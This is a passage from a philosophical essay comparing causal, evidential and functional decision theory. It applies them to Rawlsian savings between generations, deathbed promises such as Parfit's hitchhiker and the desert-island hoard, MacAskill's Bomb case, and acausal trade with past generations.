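With the earlier figures, a party who chooses saving expects to give up 1 and, unless she is in the first generation, to have received 3. If *f* is her credence that she is in the first generation, saving is worth 3(1 − *f*) − 1, or 2 − 3*f*, and not saving is worth 0. She chooses saving if *f* is below 2/3. With ten generations of equal size, *f* is 1/10 and saving is worth 1.7. Members of the first generation lose 1 by saving, but behind the veil they don't know they are first.

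This also removes the difficulty about births. A party may exist only because earlier generations saved in some peculiar pattern, but she is already certain that she exists. Her choice of principle cannot make her more certain, so the pattern has no bearing on her decision.

Mogensen argues that followers of Rawls relied on EDT all along, because they ignore the possibility that the parties might disagree, so it is not just another convenient adjustment to the theory. Suppose two parties must agree on principle P or principle Q. Agreeing on P is worth 10 to each, agreeing on Q is worth 8, and failing to agree is worth 0. Because the veil puts them in identical positions, each is sure that the other will choose as she does. Under EDT, choosing P is therefore worth 10 and choosing Q is worth 8, whatever disagreement is worth. Under CDT, a party relies on her prior credence about the other's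 choice. If she gives P a credence of 0.3, choosing P is worth 3 and choosing Q is worth 5.6, so she chooses Q, which is worse for both of them. If failing to agree were worth 7 instead of 0, she would choose P.

Mogensen concedes that a defender of CDT might find some other reason to ignore disagreement, such as a rule that each party must start with even credences. His other argument, which is harder to avoid, is that Rawls's principles regulate the inequalities people are born into, and no adult can cause the circumstances of her own birth. Parties who thought they were causing those circumstances would have to resemble souls waiting for bodies, whereas on the Evidential View they can be ordinary people who temporarily don't know who they are.

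### Case Two: a generation that may never exist

The parties know that they exist, but the principle they choose may give a second generation only a chance of existing. In Case Two, the first generation gets 5 if it does not save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13. Whether a self-interested party should choose saving depends on how she divides her credence among the people she might be.

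| Method | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Counting generations: she is equally likely to be in either generation | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | 5 |
| Counting positions: she is equally likely to be in the first generation with successors, the first without successors, or the second | (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5 | 5 |
| Counting outcomes: each result of chance is equally likely, and within each she is equally likely to be in any generation that exists | ½ × (1 + 13)/2 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

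The methods differ more if the chance of a second generation varies. A party who counts generations values saving at 7 even if that chance is one in a million. One who counts positions saves if the chance is above 1/2, and one who counts outcomes saves if it is above 2/3. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that counting generations leads to extreme concern for the far future, because every possible person counts in full, however unlikely they are to exist.

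They reject the method for a different reason, since self-interested parties might not mind that one. The method can lead people to carry out a plan that is worse for everyone. Suppose society can take a safe course, on which only the first generation ever exists and gets 2 or 10 depending on a coin toss. On the alternative course, the first generation gets 11 if it would have got 10 on the safe course. If it would have got 2, it can either remain the only generation and get 3, or create a second generation that gets 1 and get 7 itself.

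A party who counts generations would create the second generation at that point, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than 3. Looking ahead, she expects 9 on the alternative course if she is in the first generation and 1 if she is in the second. The average is 5, so she prefers the safe course, which is worth 6. Yet the same people would have had 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10 if they had taken the alternative and then remained alone. Gustafsson (2019) calls such cases value pumps in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*. In a similar case, people who count positions end up with 1 or 17 when they could have had 2 or 18.

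The parties avoid this by evaluating outcomes. They value each complete history by its average well-being and maximise the expected value. A later choice that raises the average on one branch also raises the expected value at the start, so foreseeing that choice never gives them a reason to avoid the branch. Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would adopt ex post average utilitarianism, the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected average well-being.

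The dispute resembles one about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and does not remember the earlier waking. The question is whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Counting positions corresponds to 1/3 and counting outcomes to 1/2. Followers of EDT who answer 1/3 are vulnerable to a set of bets that loses them money however the coin lands. This does not settle the matter in favour of counting outcomes, because the bets require one person to accept them at every waking, and successive generations are different people. The argument from value pumps is therefore more important.

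### What the average costs

A party who counts outcomes does not save in Case Two, so the evidential contract does not always favour posterity. It can also favour options that look worse for everyone. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the parties choose between a certain option, which gives the first generation 6 and the second 2, and a gamble. The gamble has even chances of two outcomes: both generations exist with 1 each, or the first exists alone with 9. The expected average is 4 for the certain option and 5 for the gamble, so the parties gamble. But the first generation can expect only 5 from the gamble, and the second gets 1 if it exists, so each does worse by 1 than under the certain option.

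Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that a party has no reason to compare the options generation by generation, because the gamble makes her more likely to be in the first generation. This is fair, but a party who counts positions could give much the same answer. They also object that counting positions can be worse for each generation in this way, but that objection is weak if counting outcomes has the same defect. Only the value pump separates the two methods.

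Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, give an example that is harder to accept. A coin toss determines whether Ann exists. If it lands heads she has a well-being of 1, and if it lands tails she never lives. Bob exists either way, and only his prospects depend on the choice:

| | Heads: Ann has 1 | Tails: Ann does not exist | Expected average |
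|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Bob has 1 | Bob has 7 | (1 + 7)/2 = 4 |
| Option B | Bob has 9 | Bob has 1 | (5 + 1)/2 = 3 |

Option B gives Bob an even chance of 9 or 1, compared with 7 or 1 under option A, and the choice makes no difference to Ann. The rule nevertheless favours A, because Bob's good luck raises the average more when Ann isn't there. This makes sense to a party behind the veil, who is certain to be Bob after tails but might be Ann after heads, and so would like Bob's good luck to come with tails. Outside the veil, A is worse for Bob, the only person the choice affects.

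Average utilitarianism also faces older objections. One is that whether it is good to have a child today could depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Even a happy child could lower the average if the Egyptians were happier. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that such judgments don't influence the parties, who care only about their own lives. They admit that the objections might instead count against Rawls's whole approach. Gustafsson and Spears's example seems to count against it, at least if a just choice should not sacrifice Bob's prospects without benefiting anyone.

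### Outside the veil

In the contract, the correlation between generations comes from assuming full compliance, which real generations have no guarantee of. If *g* is the amount by which choosing to save raises people's credence that their predecessors saved, the news is worth 3*g* and exceeds the cost of 1 only if *g* is above 1/3. Full compliance sets *g* at 1. But people outside the veil can see the railways, schools and debts they have inherited. This knowledge screens off the evidence their own saving would otherwise give them about their predecessors, so *g* is close to 0. They are in the same position as the nephew, who already knows that his aunt left him the house.

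Rawls treated noncompliance by earlier generations as a question for a separate part of his theory. Daniel Attas argues in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* that the imagined agreement can include mutual relations between generations even if none exist in reality. That is enough for an argument about which principles are just, but it doesn't give a living person a self-interested reason to follow them. A taxpayer who accepts the argument may vote to save because justice requires it. She need not treat her vote as good news about her ancestors, and she can follow CDT in her other decisions.

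Brandstedt likewise distinguishes the problem within Rawls's model from practical problems such as climate change. He objects to revisions of the model that have no basis in how citizens of a democracy think about fairness. His own revision relies on an idea like Scheffler's, that many things people value depend on being continued. To the goods that every party wants, whatever else she turns out to care about, he would add what he calls the sustainability of values. Saving would then help cause something the parties want, so followers of CDT could agree to it too.

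## Functional decision theory and the promise to a dying person

Under CDT and EDT, his aunt's trust gives the nephew no reason to keep the orchard, because he, like the taxpayer, already knows what he has inherited. Under FDT it might, because his aunt may have modelled his decision procedure before she died. Decision theorists usually discuss promises of this kind using a case about a stranger and a car.

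### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of a problem from Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She will be unable to make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. She drives him to the city, and he is now standing near a cash machine.

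A follower of CDT doesn't pay, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT doesn't pay either, because he already knows that he is safe and all he would learn from paying is that he is $1,000 poorer. But if he foresees this while still in the desert, he can't honestly say that he will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him there.

A follower of FDT compares two policies. If his policy is to pay, the driver rescues him 99% of the time, and his expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If his policy is to refuse, his expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. He therefore pays, even though he is already safe.

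Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's problem is the same as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent should take both boxes, though the payoffs have the same structure. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved his life. If so, the feeling that he should pay may come more from morality than from decision theory, and the same could be true of the feeling that we should keep promises to the dying.

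### The hoard on the desert island

Philosophers arguing about utilitarianism have often discussed a promise to a man dying on a desert island, because only the survivor will know whether she keeps it. To give the promise the structure of Parfit's problem, suppose the man has buried a hoard worth 100 and will reveal where it is only if he expects the survivor to give 30 of it to a cause he has chosen. He asks for her word, watches her face as she gives it, tells her where to dig, and dies. She finds the hoard, and a ship takes her home. For now, suppose she cares only about how much of the money she ends up with.

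Under CDT, keeping the promise is worth 70 and breaking it is worth 100. The figures are the same under EDT, because she already knows that the man told her. Followers of both theories therefore break the promise and keep everything.

Under FDT, she also has to consider what the man would have done if she were someone who would break her word. Let *p* be the probability that he correctly predicts whether she will keep her word. If he expects her to break it, he says nothing and she gets 0.

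Policy of keeping the promise: *p* × 70 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 70*p*

Policy of breaking it: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 100 = 100(1 − *p*)

Keeping the promise is the better policy if *p* is above 10/17, or about 0.59. If the man is right nine times in ten, keeping is worth 63 and breaking is worth 10. The threshold rises with the size of the request. If he wants a share *s* of the hoard, his accuracy has to exceed 100/(200 − *s*), so a man who asks for 90 has to be right about 91% of the time.

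Using a single figure for accuracy assumes that he is equally good at recognising honest people and cheats. A trusting man might confide in nearly all honest people and many cheats. Let *a* be the chance that he tells someone who will keep the promise and *b* the chance that he tells someone who will break it. The policy of keeping the promise is then worth 70*a* and the policy of breaking it is worth 100*b*, so a follower of FDT keeps the promise if *b* is less than 0.7*a*. If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.6, keeping is worth 66.5 and breaking is worth 60. If *b* rises to 0.7, breaking is worth 70 and she breaks the promise.

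### Choosing as if the man had not yet spoken

Under FDT, the survivor still considers the possibility that the man stayed silent, even though she knows he told her. Her choice is updateless because she follows the policy that was best before he spoke. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that this feature can be separated from the rest of FDT.

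They classify decision theories in two ways. A theory can link choices to outcomes by evidence, by physical causes, or by logical dependence on a shared procedure. It can also be updateless, which means that the agent compares whole decision rules (what to do on each possible observation) without first taking her actual observations into account. Ordinary CDT and EDT do take them into account, but both have updateless versions. When the boxes are transparent, the updateless versions of CDT, EDT and FDT all take one box, while a version of FDT that used the observation would take both. The agent therefore leaves the thousand behind because her theory is updateless. The logical link matters in other problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where even an updateless follower of CDT defects.

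On the island, the survivor's intention may affect her expression, which affects whether the man talks. These are ordinary causes, so an updateless follower of CDT also keeps the promise. A standard follower of CDT would at least want to bind herself to keep it. If the man predicts correctly nine times in ten, a contract that forced her to pay would raise her expected payoff from 10 to 63, so she would give up as much as 53 to sign it.

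Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. A follower of FDT gets the benefit of a binding contract without having to make one. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse.

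A survivor who defends CDT can accept all this and still keep the money. Signing a contract on the beach causes the man to talk, but giving the money to his cause a year later has no effect that she wants. She can agree that it was useful to be the sort of person who pays, and be pleased that the man took her for one. The remaining dispute is whether an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth having.

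### When the reason disappears

If the man would have told anyone, *a* equals *b*, and a follower of FDT keeps the whole hoard. This may be the usual case, because a dying man with nobody else to tell loses nothing by talking. If he cares only about his cause, even a 10% chance that the survivor will pay is better than leaving the hoard in the ground. The driver in the desert has more reason to be selective, because taking a passenger to the city uses her time and petrol. The dying man would need a further motive to stay silent in front of a likely cheat, such as hating the thought of making a cheat rich.

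The reason to keep the promise also disappears if he can't tell what she intends. Suppose he met her that morning, has a fever, and would confide in half of all strangers whatever their intentions. He may be cautious about whom he tells, but his caution doesn't depend on what she will do. A policy of keeping the promise is then worth 35, and a policy of breaking it is worth 50.

Under FDT, she also has no reason of this kind to keep her promise if his trust brought her nothing. Suppose there is no hoard, and he asks her to tend some flowers after his death, which would lower her payoff by 5. A policy of keeping such promises gains her nothing, however accurately he predicts her behavior, so under FDT she lets the flowers die if she cares only about herself. Many people would feel more bound by this promise than by one that had made them rich.

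FDT can support tending the flowers if she was fond of him. Suppose his peace of mind in his last hours is worth 20 to her, and he has it only if he believes her. Tending the flowers is then worth 20*a* − 5 and neglecting them is worth 20*b*, so she tends them if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.25. Under CDT and EDT, his peace of mind gives her no reason to go on watering them, because it is in the past.

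### What moral theories make of the promise

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After he is rescued, he decides that a hospital would do more good with the money. Smart defends extreme utilitarianism, now usually called act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences and that moral rules are only rules of thumb. Breaking a promise normally weakens people's faith in promises, but nobody else knows about this one.

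Smart admits that breaking the promise would slightly weaken his habit of keeping his word, and that he would have to lie whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted. He is fairly sure that in practice he would pay the jockey club. He still thinks that he *ought* to pay the hospital, and that it would be rational for other people to condemn him if they found out, say from a note in a bottle. He calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey a rule after working out that breaking it would do more good. He compares people who do this to sailors who have an almanac that is right 99% of the time, calculate their true position directly, and then steer by the almanac anyway.

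A follower of FDT keeps the promise because this particular man's trust depended on what she would do, whatever the usual results of keeping promises, so she isn't making the sailors' mistake. She can also share Smart's benevolence. Suppose the fortune would do 100 units of good at the hospital, 70 at the jockey club, and none if the friend had let it go to waste. The calculation is then the same as for the hoard, and she pays the jockey club if he was a good enough judge of her. But suppose he would otherwise have found a second castaway who was sure to pay the jockey club. She then risks nothing by being someone who would break the promise, because the fortune does 70 units of good if he recognizes this about her and 100 if he doesn't, so she pays the hospital.

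Smart borrows from the philosopher A. K. Stout a distinction between two forms of the objection "But suppose everyone did the same". In its causal form, the objection is that breaking a promise will probably lead other people to break theirs. This form doesn't apply on the island, because secrecy removes that danger. In its hypothetical form, the objection is that it would be bad if everyone broke such promises, whether or not anyone would follow the example. Smart associates this form with restricted utilitarianism, the view that people should judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences.

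Like the hypothetical form of restricted utilitarianism, FDT considers more than what the act causes. But a follower of FDT imagines a change only where someone runs or models her decision procedure, which on the island may mean only in her own head and the dying man's. If he never modeled how she would decide, she imagines a change only in her own decision and its effects. A restricted utilitarian would still ask what would happen if survivors in general broke their promises.

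Smart comes close to FDT in another example. During a drought, the authorities forbid people to water their gardens, and he considers watering a few flowers in secret. He thinks he should not if most people can be expected to reason as he does, because "what is rational for him will be rational for others". This is much like what Hofstadter named superrationality 27 years later. Smart doesn't apply this reasoning to the island, where his friend might also have worked out what an extreme utilitarian would do with a fortune.

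Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, reviews how other philosophers have treated such cases. In 1939, W. D. Ross imagined a man who promises a dying person that he will pass on that person's property to a chosen heir. The heir doesn't know about the promise, and somebody else would make better use of the property. Ross thought the survivor had a duty to keep the promise, distinct from his duty to do good. The utilitarian Peter Singer replied that people need habits of keeping promises, but may break a promise when the benefit clearly outweighs the damage to useful practices and to the expectations the promise raised.

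*Promising, Expecting, and Utility* (Narveson 1971) defends the utilitarian account of promising, which Narveson said many people had given up on. Liberman reports his view that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise once it was clear that the person they had made it to no longer cared. If the dead no longer care about anything, this applies to both the jockey club promise and the promise to tend the flowers. Páll Árdal thought deathbed promises too unusual to teach us much about ordinary ones, though he noted that people die happier if they know that survivors generally keep them. Liberman answers that this won't cover every case, and that secret promises are among the difficult ones. A single secret betrayal doesn't change the general practice. The survivor who tends the flowers has a more personal version of Árdal's reason, because her friend was comforted by his judgement of her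 in particular.

Alastair Norcross describes a man, John, who promises his dying grandfather that he will return a statue to the abandoned temple it came from. On the way, a merchant offers him money for it, and selling would do more good. Norcross suggests that people approve of John's keeping the promise because a decent person would find it hard to break, or because a firm disposition to keep promises does more good over a lifetime than a weaker one. He doesn't conclude that returning the statue is the right act. A follower of FDT does conclude that keeping a promise is the right act when her disposition to keep promises earned the other person's trust and that trust produced something she values.

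Theories that base promises on something other than good results also have trouble with the dead. Taylor, who doubts that events after death can harm anyone, argues that none of the four main accounts of what we owe a promisee can explain a duty to someone who has died. On these accounts, a promise binds because it gives the promisee authority over what the promisor does, because it invites trust, because it provides assurance, or because the promisee relies on it. A dead person can't exercise authority or release anyone from a promise, and no longer trusts, needs assurance or makes plans. One could answer that the man on the island relied on the survivor when he told her his secret, and that his death doesn't undo this. Taylor instead concludes that breaking the promise can't wrong the dead promisee but could wrong living people. It is hard to see who those people would be in the island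 case, since no one else alive knows the secret.

Taylor's argument doesn't undermine FDT's reason for keeping the promise, because that reason doesn't require the dead man to have a claim on the survivor or to benefit when she keeps it. She keeps the promise because of what she stood to gain from being trustworthy. Her reason is therefore not a duty to him, and it doesn't apply if she had nothing to gain.

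### A predictor who is long dead

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tests the theory with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she chose the right-hand one in the simulation. The predictor, whose error rate was one in a trillion trillion, left a note explaining that she had predicted the person would take the right-hand box.

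A follower of FDT takes the left-hand box. If that is her policy, the predictor almost always leaves the box empty and she saves $100. Her chance of burning is 10⁻²⁴, so the policy is better unless burning to death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks taking the left-hand box is plainly wrong, because she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle of Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain what each option will bring her should choose the one that brings her most.

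Defenders of FDT answer that the assessment should include the predictor's failure rate. Judged in advance, the policy of taking the left-hand box almost never leads to a fire. Some also complain that the story is incomplete, because the agent's response to a note matters only if the simulated agent saw the same note. They can fairly ask for this detail, but MacAskill could easily add it, and the agent would still face a bomb.

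The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also counts against keeping the promise, because the survivor knows that she will have 100 if she breaks it and 70 if she keeps it. Anyone who accepts the principle must reject FDT's reason for paying, although a survivor who made the mistake of paying would lose 30, not her life.

The two cases might deserve different verdicts because only the survivor has benefited. She makes her sacrifice only if the man trusted her, so even after making it she is 70 better off than if he had stayed silent. The person who takes the bomb has had no benefit. The predictor expected her to take the other box, and she dies because that forecast was wrong. Someone could hold that people are required to make sacrifices only for benefits they have received. FDT doesn't make this distinction, because it averages over lucky and unlucky results.

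Having benefited doesn't seem to be reason enough, either. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor, accurate 99.9% of the time, who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no further benefit. Someone who wakes and enjoys thirty good years has gained far more than the survivor did, and under FDT she should now cut off her leg. If this seems mad and paying the dead man's cause does not, that is probably because the cause receives some money and the survivor gave her word. Those considerations would apply even if the man couldn't read faces.

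Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls several of the theory's recommendations "insane". In his example, a man can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under FDT he should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresees a refusal is unlikely to make the threat. Schwarz objects that the man already faces the threat, so avoiding it isn't one of his options. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

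His more useful point is that "doing better" has two meanings. Among survivors who have dug up the hoard, those who break the promise have 100 and those who keep it have 70. Among all castaways who meet such a man, those who would keep the promise average 63 if he is right nine times in ten, and those who would break it average 10. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second comparison. Schwarz agrees that this comparison would matter to an engineer designing an agent, but notes that the best design would depend on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish agents who use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, because they think a fair problem may reward people for what they do or would do, but not for how they decide.

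In Schwarz's case of Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So a follower of FDT has children. But he is already alive, so a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and has a much better life. If the case is sound, a logical tie to a dead person's choice can leave an agent much worse off, even when the dead person never tried to predict what the agent would do.

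Schwarz would instead make people trustworthy by having them care about more than themselves. Suppose the survivor values keeping her promise to the dying man at 40 for its own sake. Under CDT, keeping the promise is then worth 110 and breaking it is worth 100, so she pays. If the man can see what sort of person she is, he will tell her where to dig. The same concern would lead her to tend the flowers, and it doesn't require anyone to burn. This approach doesn't help a purely selfish survivor, and Schwarz allows that such people might do better over a lifetime by following FDT.

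### Loyalty to an earlier commitment

Another reply is to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational in the ordinary sense. Followers of CDT and EDT agree that people should sometimes bind themselves in advance. Someone could therefore make a general commitment now to act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to have committed to. She would then pay the driver and keep her promise to the dying man. She doesn't believe that paying changes the past, and may even think it foolish by the standards of decision theory, but she pays out of loyalty to the earlier self who made the commitment. In Bomb, she takes the left-hand box because she can't bring herself to betray that self. Whether a real person could do this is a psychological question.

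This account suits the island case well, because the survivor actually commits herself before the man decides whether to talk. It also makes her conduct easier to understand, because it resembles the way people keep ordinary resolutions. People resolve at night to get up early and then get up partly because they resolved to, although at dawn they would rather stay in bed.

The reply suits the nephew less well. If he made no promise and first thought about these questions after his aunt's funeral, he has no earlier commitment to honour. The reply can cover him only if it extends to commitments he would have been wise to make, but no earlier self made those, so he isn't being loyal to anyone. He would be following FDT, and he would need the usual arguments for it.

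It is also unclear why an agent should be loyal to her earlier self when breaking the commitment would now be better for her. Like the dead man, her earlier self can't enforce the commitment, complain or release her from it. Someone who doubts that she has reason to keep her promise to him may well also doubt that she has reason to be loyal to the person she was on the beach.

### Finding out what depends on the choice

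A follower of FDT also needs to know which events depend on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how she could learn this, and MacDermott and colleagues explain why it is harder to learn than what the other theories require. A follower of EDT could observe what many similar people do and what they get. A follower of CDT could learn from an experiment that assigned acts at random. For an updateless version of CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead. She might train some castaways to keep their promises and others to break them, send each to a dying man, and count how often he talks. This would measure *a* and *b* directly. FDT would require an experiment that changes the output of a mathematical function everywhere at once, and nobody has explained, even in principle, how to run one.

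The survivor doesn't need that knowledge if the man was simply reading her face. But MacAskill points out that a predictor might instead go by nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two, or by the agent's past behavior. He thinks that most predictions would work this way, and that followers of FDT would then have to take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. If the dying man told the survivor his secret because she was Scottish, he would have told her whatever rule she followed, and under FDT she keeps the money.

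Many forecasts fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the man trusted the survivor because she reminded him of his daughter, who thought hard before making a promise and then always kept it. He would have a crude idea of how the survivor reasons. MacAskill imagines making such a forecast more sophisticated in tiny steps. At some step the survivor would have to switch from keeping the whole hoard to giving up 30 of it, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change could make that difference.

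He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The same machinery would compute the negative of each sum if the sign means there what it means here, but would do exactly what ours does if the sign marks positive numbers there.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that if FDT relies only on how strongly two people's choices correlate, it becomes an updateless form of EDT and again faces the case in which a harmless pleasure is a sign of cancer. MacDermott and colleagues are less worried. They think updateless EDT would probably be an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined. An agent using updateless EDT needs only a record of how often dying people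 confide in those who go on to keep their promises.

The nephew has no such record and only one aunt. Suppose the house is worth 100 to him if he sells the orchard and 90 if he keeps it, and that he would have had nothing if she had chosen a cousin. Under FDT he should keep the orchard if she was less than 90% as likely to leave the house to someone who would sell as to someone who wouldn't. This condition may not hold, even though she chose him because she expected him to keep the orchard. She based that expectation on years of watching a boy who kept his word out of habit and affection. She is unlikely to have asked what he would conclude as a man with a builder's offer, after comparing policies. If she never modelled that reasoning, its conclusion could not have affected her will, and he should sell under FDT. The survivor has a better case for paying, provided that she had already thought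 the matter through when she gave her word and the man was watching her face.

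## Honouring past generations as a trade with them

The nephew's aunt probably never modelled how he would reason about the orchard. But past generations as a whole planted, built and saved for posterity over thousands of years, and perhaps they did more of it because they expected later people to respect their wishes. If so, the living have already benefited from that expectation, and someone might argue that they should respect those wishes in return.

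### What each side must predict

In acausal trade, two agents each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do likewise, even if they can't communicate or affect each other's actions. Each must think it likely enough that the other exists and work out what the other wants. Each must also expect the other to predict whether it will get anything in return, and to give nothing if it expects nothing back. Otherwise, an agent could benefit without giving anything in return.

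Suppose that in 1900 a woman considers planting an avenue of oaks outside her village. She would like the villagers of 2000 to keep her name on it. Her half of the exchange is causal, because the avenue can't carry her name unless she plants it. Even if she has never heard of acausal trade, she can judge from how villagers treat other benefactors whether they are likely to remember her.

The villagers' half of the trade can't affect whether she plants, because the oaks are already there. As with the promise on the island, only FDT can count the oaks as a reason to keep her name. Suppose the avenue is worth 100 to the villagers, or 95 if they keep the name and hold a small ceremony each spring. Let *a* be the chance that she plants if the villagers are people who will keep the name, and *b* the chance if they are people who will drop it. Keeping the name is then worth 95*a* and dropping it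 100*b*.

If half of such women would plant anyway for the shade, *b* is 0.5, and the villagers should keep the name only if *a* is above about 0.526. Suppose one woman in four wonders what the villagers will decide, and their willingness to remember her raises her chance of planting by 5 percentage points. Then *a* is only 0.5125, so keeping the name is worth 48.7 and dropping it is worth 50. If the burden of remembering her were 1 instead of 5, keeping the name would be worth 50.7. Less burdensome honours are therefore easier to defend as a trade, though nobody knows the values of *a* and *b*.

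### A standing promise across time

Chen's *What We Owe the Past* (2022) makes a broader moral case for honouring the dead. He asks readers to imagine that they are conservationists who have left a fund to save rainforests. In 2100 their grandchildren laugh at the will and spend the money on wiping out nearly every species, keeping only the six cutest and whatever they eat. Chen thinks the living have obligations to people whose values they no longer share. He accepts that these obligations are limited and suggests looking for easy ways to meet them, such as visiting graves and upholding wills.

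One reader replied that the example works only because most people sympathise with the conservationist. If she had wanted the cute animals and her grandchildren had preferred the rainforest, few readers would be outraged. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't address the claim that predecessors might have done less for people they expected to ignore them.

Chen also applies the idea to a single life. At 17 he was confirmed as a Catholic, which committed him to attending Mass every Sunday. At 27 he has doubts about the Church but still goes at least 95% of the time, partly because he wants his 37-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously. In a footnote, he describes a standing promise among all the stages of a life, an idea he credits to one of his editors. Under this promise, later selves honour earlier selves' strong commitments up to a point, so each self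 gives up a little freedom and gains some influence over later ones. Chen likes this description but hesitates to call it acausal trade, a term he isn't sure he understands.

Most of what he describes works by ordinary causation. At 37 he will remember what he did at 27, and each Sunday at Mass strengthens the habit. His conduct may also be evidence about a later self who shares his temperament. Only the part of the standing promise that involves his 17-year-old self needs a non-causal theory, because going to Mass now can't make that earlier self more willing to commit.

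Another reader thought that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, made the argument straightforward. Past people were more likely to consider his preferences if they expected him to honour theirs, so the right amount of deference was unlikely to be zero. Someone replied that such informal arguments easily become "reference class tennis", a dispute over which group to count oneself in, like the nephew's question about which heirs he belonged with. Both readers have a point, since the effect may well be above zero, but that is not enough to justify a particular sacrifice.

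### Children who are watching

One person who replied to *What We Owe the Past* suggests that the real mechanism "is not truly acausal". If his children weren't watching, he would not expect his treatment of his elders to affect how his descendants treated him.

The economists Cox and Stark (2004) model this mechanism in *On the Demand for Grandchildren*, calling it the demonstration effect. A woman chooses how much help, *x*, to give her mother. With probability π her daughter will simply copy her, and otherwise the daughter will give whatever amount, *y*, suits the daughter best. The woman's expected utility is:

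EU = π · U(x, x) + (1 − π) · U(x, y)

The first term inside each U is the help she gives, which takes effort, and the second is the help she gets. Suppose giving *x* lowers her utility by *x*, and getting *h* raises it by 4√*h*. Her best choice is then *x* = 4π². She gives 4 units if her daughter is certain to copy her, 1 if the chance is even, and nothing if she has no daughter, since in this model she doesn't care about her mother.

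In an American survey, Cox and Stark found that having a child increased people's contact with their own parents by 7%. This is weak evidence for the model, because grandparents also want to see their grandchildren. People whose grandparent had moved in with the family during their childhood were 27% more likely to have had a parent move in with them, which is stronger evidence. An association remained after the researchers allowed for income and wealth. In another survey, 52% of respondents disagreed with the statement that they wouldn't do for their parents what they had seen their parents do, and 11% agreed. These findings concern care for living parents, but children can copy a visit to a grave in the same way.

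Some people nevertheless offer filial duty as an everyday example of acausal trade. Parents have a child partly because they expect care in old age, and the child later provides it, though doing so can't cause their earlier decision to have a child. A sceptic would call this an investment. Whether either description fits depends on which of the parents' decisions we consider.

When parents teach a child to be dutiful, they cause the behaviour they hope for. When they decide to conceive, they can only go by how children usually turn out, so their forecast cannot depend on what this particular child later concludes. The best candidate for a trade is a decision they make once they know the child, such as paying for a fifteen-year-old son's apprenticeship because they judge that he will look after them. If they foresaw how he would reason as an adult, FDT might give him a reason to look after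 them. Most people who care for their parents would say more simply that they are responding to what their parents did for them.

### A dollar from 3000 BC

In *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, the economist Robin Hanson derives a far larger debt to the dead from the standard methods of cost-benefit analysis. These methods value what people want as well as what they experience, so doing something a dead person wanted counts as a benefit. They also use interest rates to compare sums at different dates. Hanson reports that nearly riskless returns, such as the rent on land relative to its price, stayed above 9% a year from 3000 BC to 1350 AD. At 9% a year, money would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁶² over those 4,349 years.

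If someone in 3000 BC would have paid the equivalent of a dollar to have people speak his name today, the calculation supports speaking it at any cost below 10¹⁶² dollars. Almost any ancient wish would pass this test. Hanson doesn't recommend acting on the result, which would bankrupt the living without coming close to a deal that benefits both sides. He blames high interest rates. Many people would have set up trusts that grew for centuries and then paid their descendants to remember them or pray to their gods, but many such arrangements are legally unenforceable, partly because the common law's rule against perpetuities limits how long a will can control property. Without such limits, Hanson thinks, these funds would have come to dominate the economy and pushed interest rates down, and the wishes of the distant dead would count for much less.

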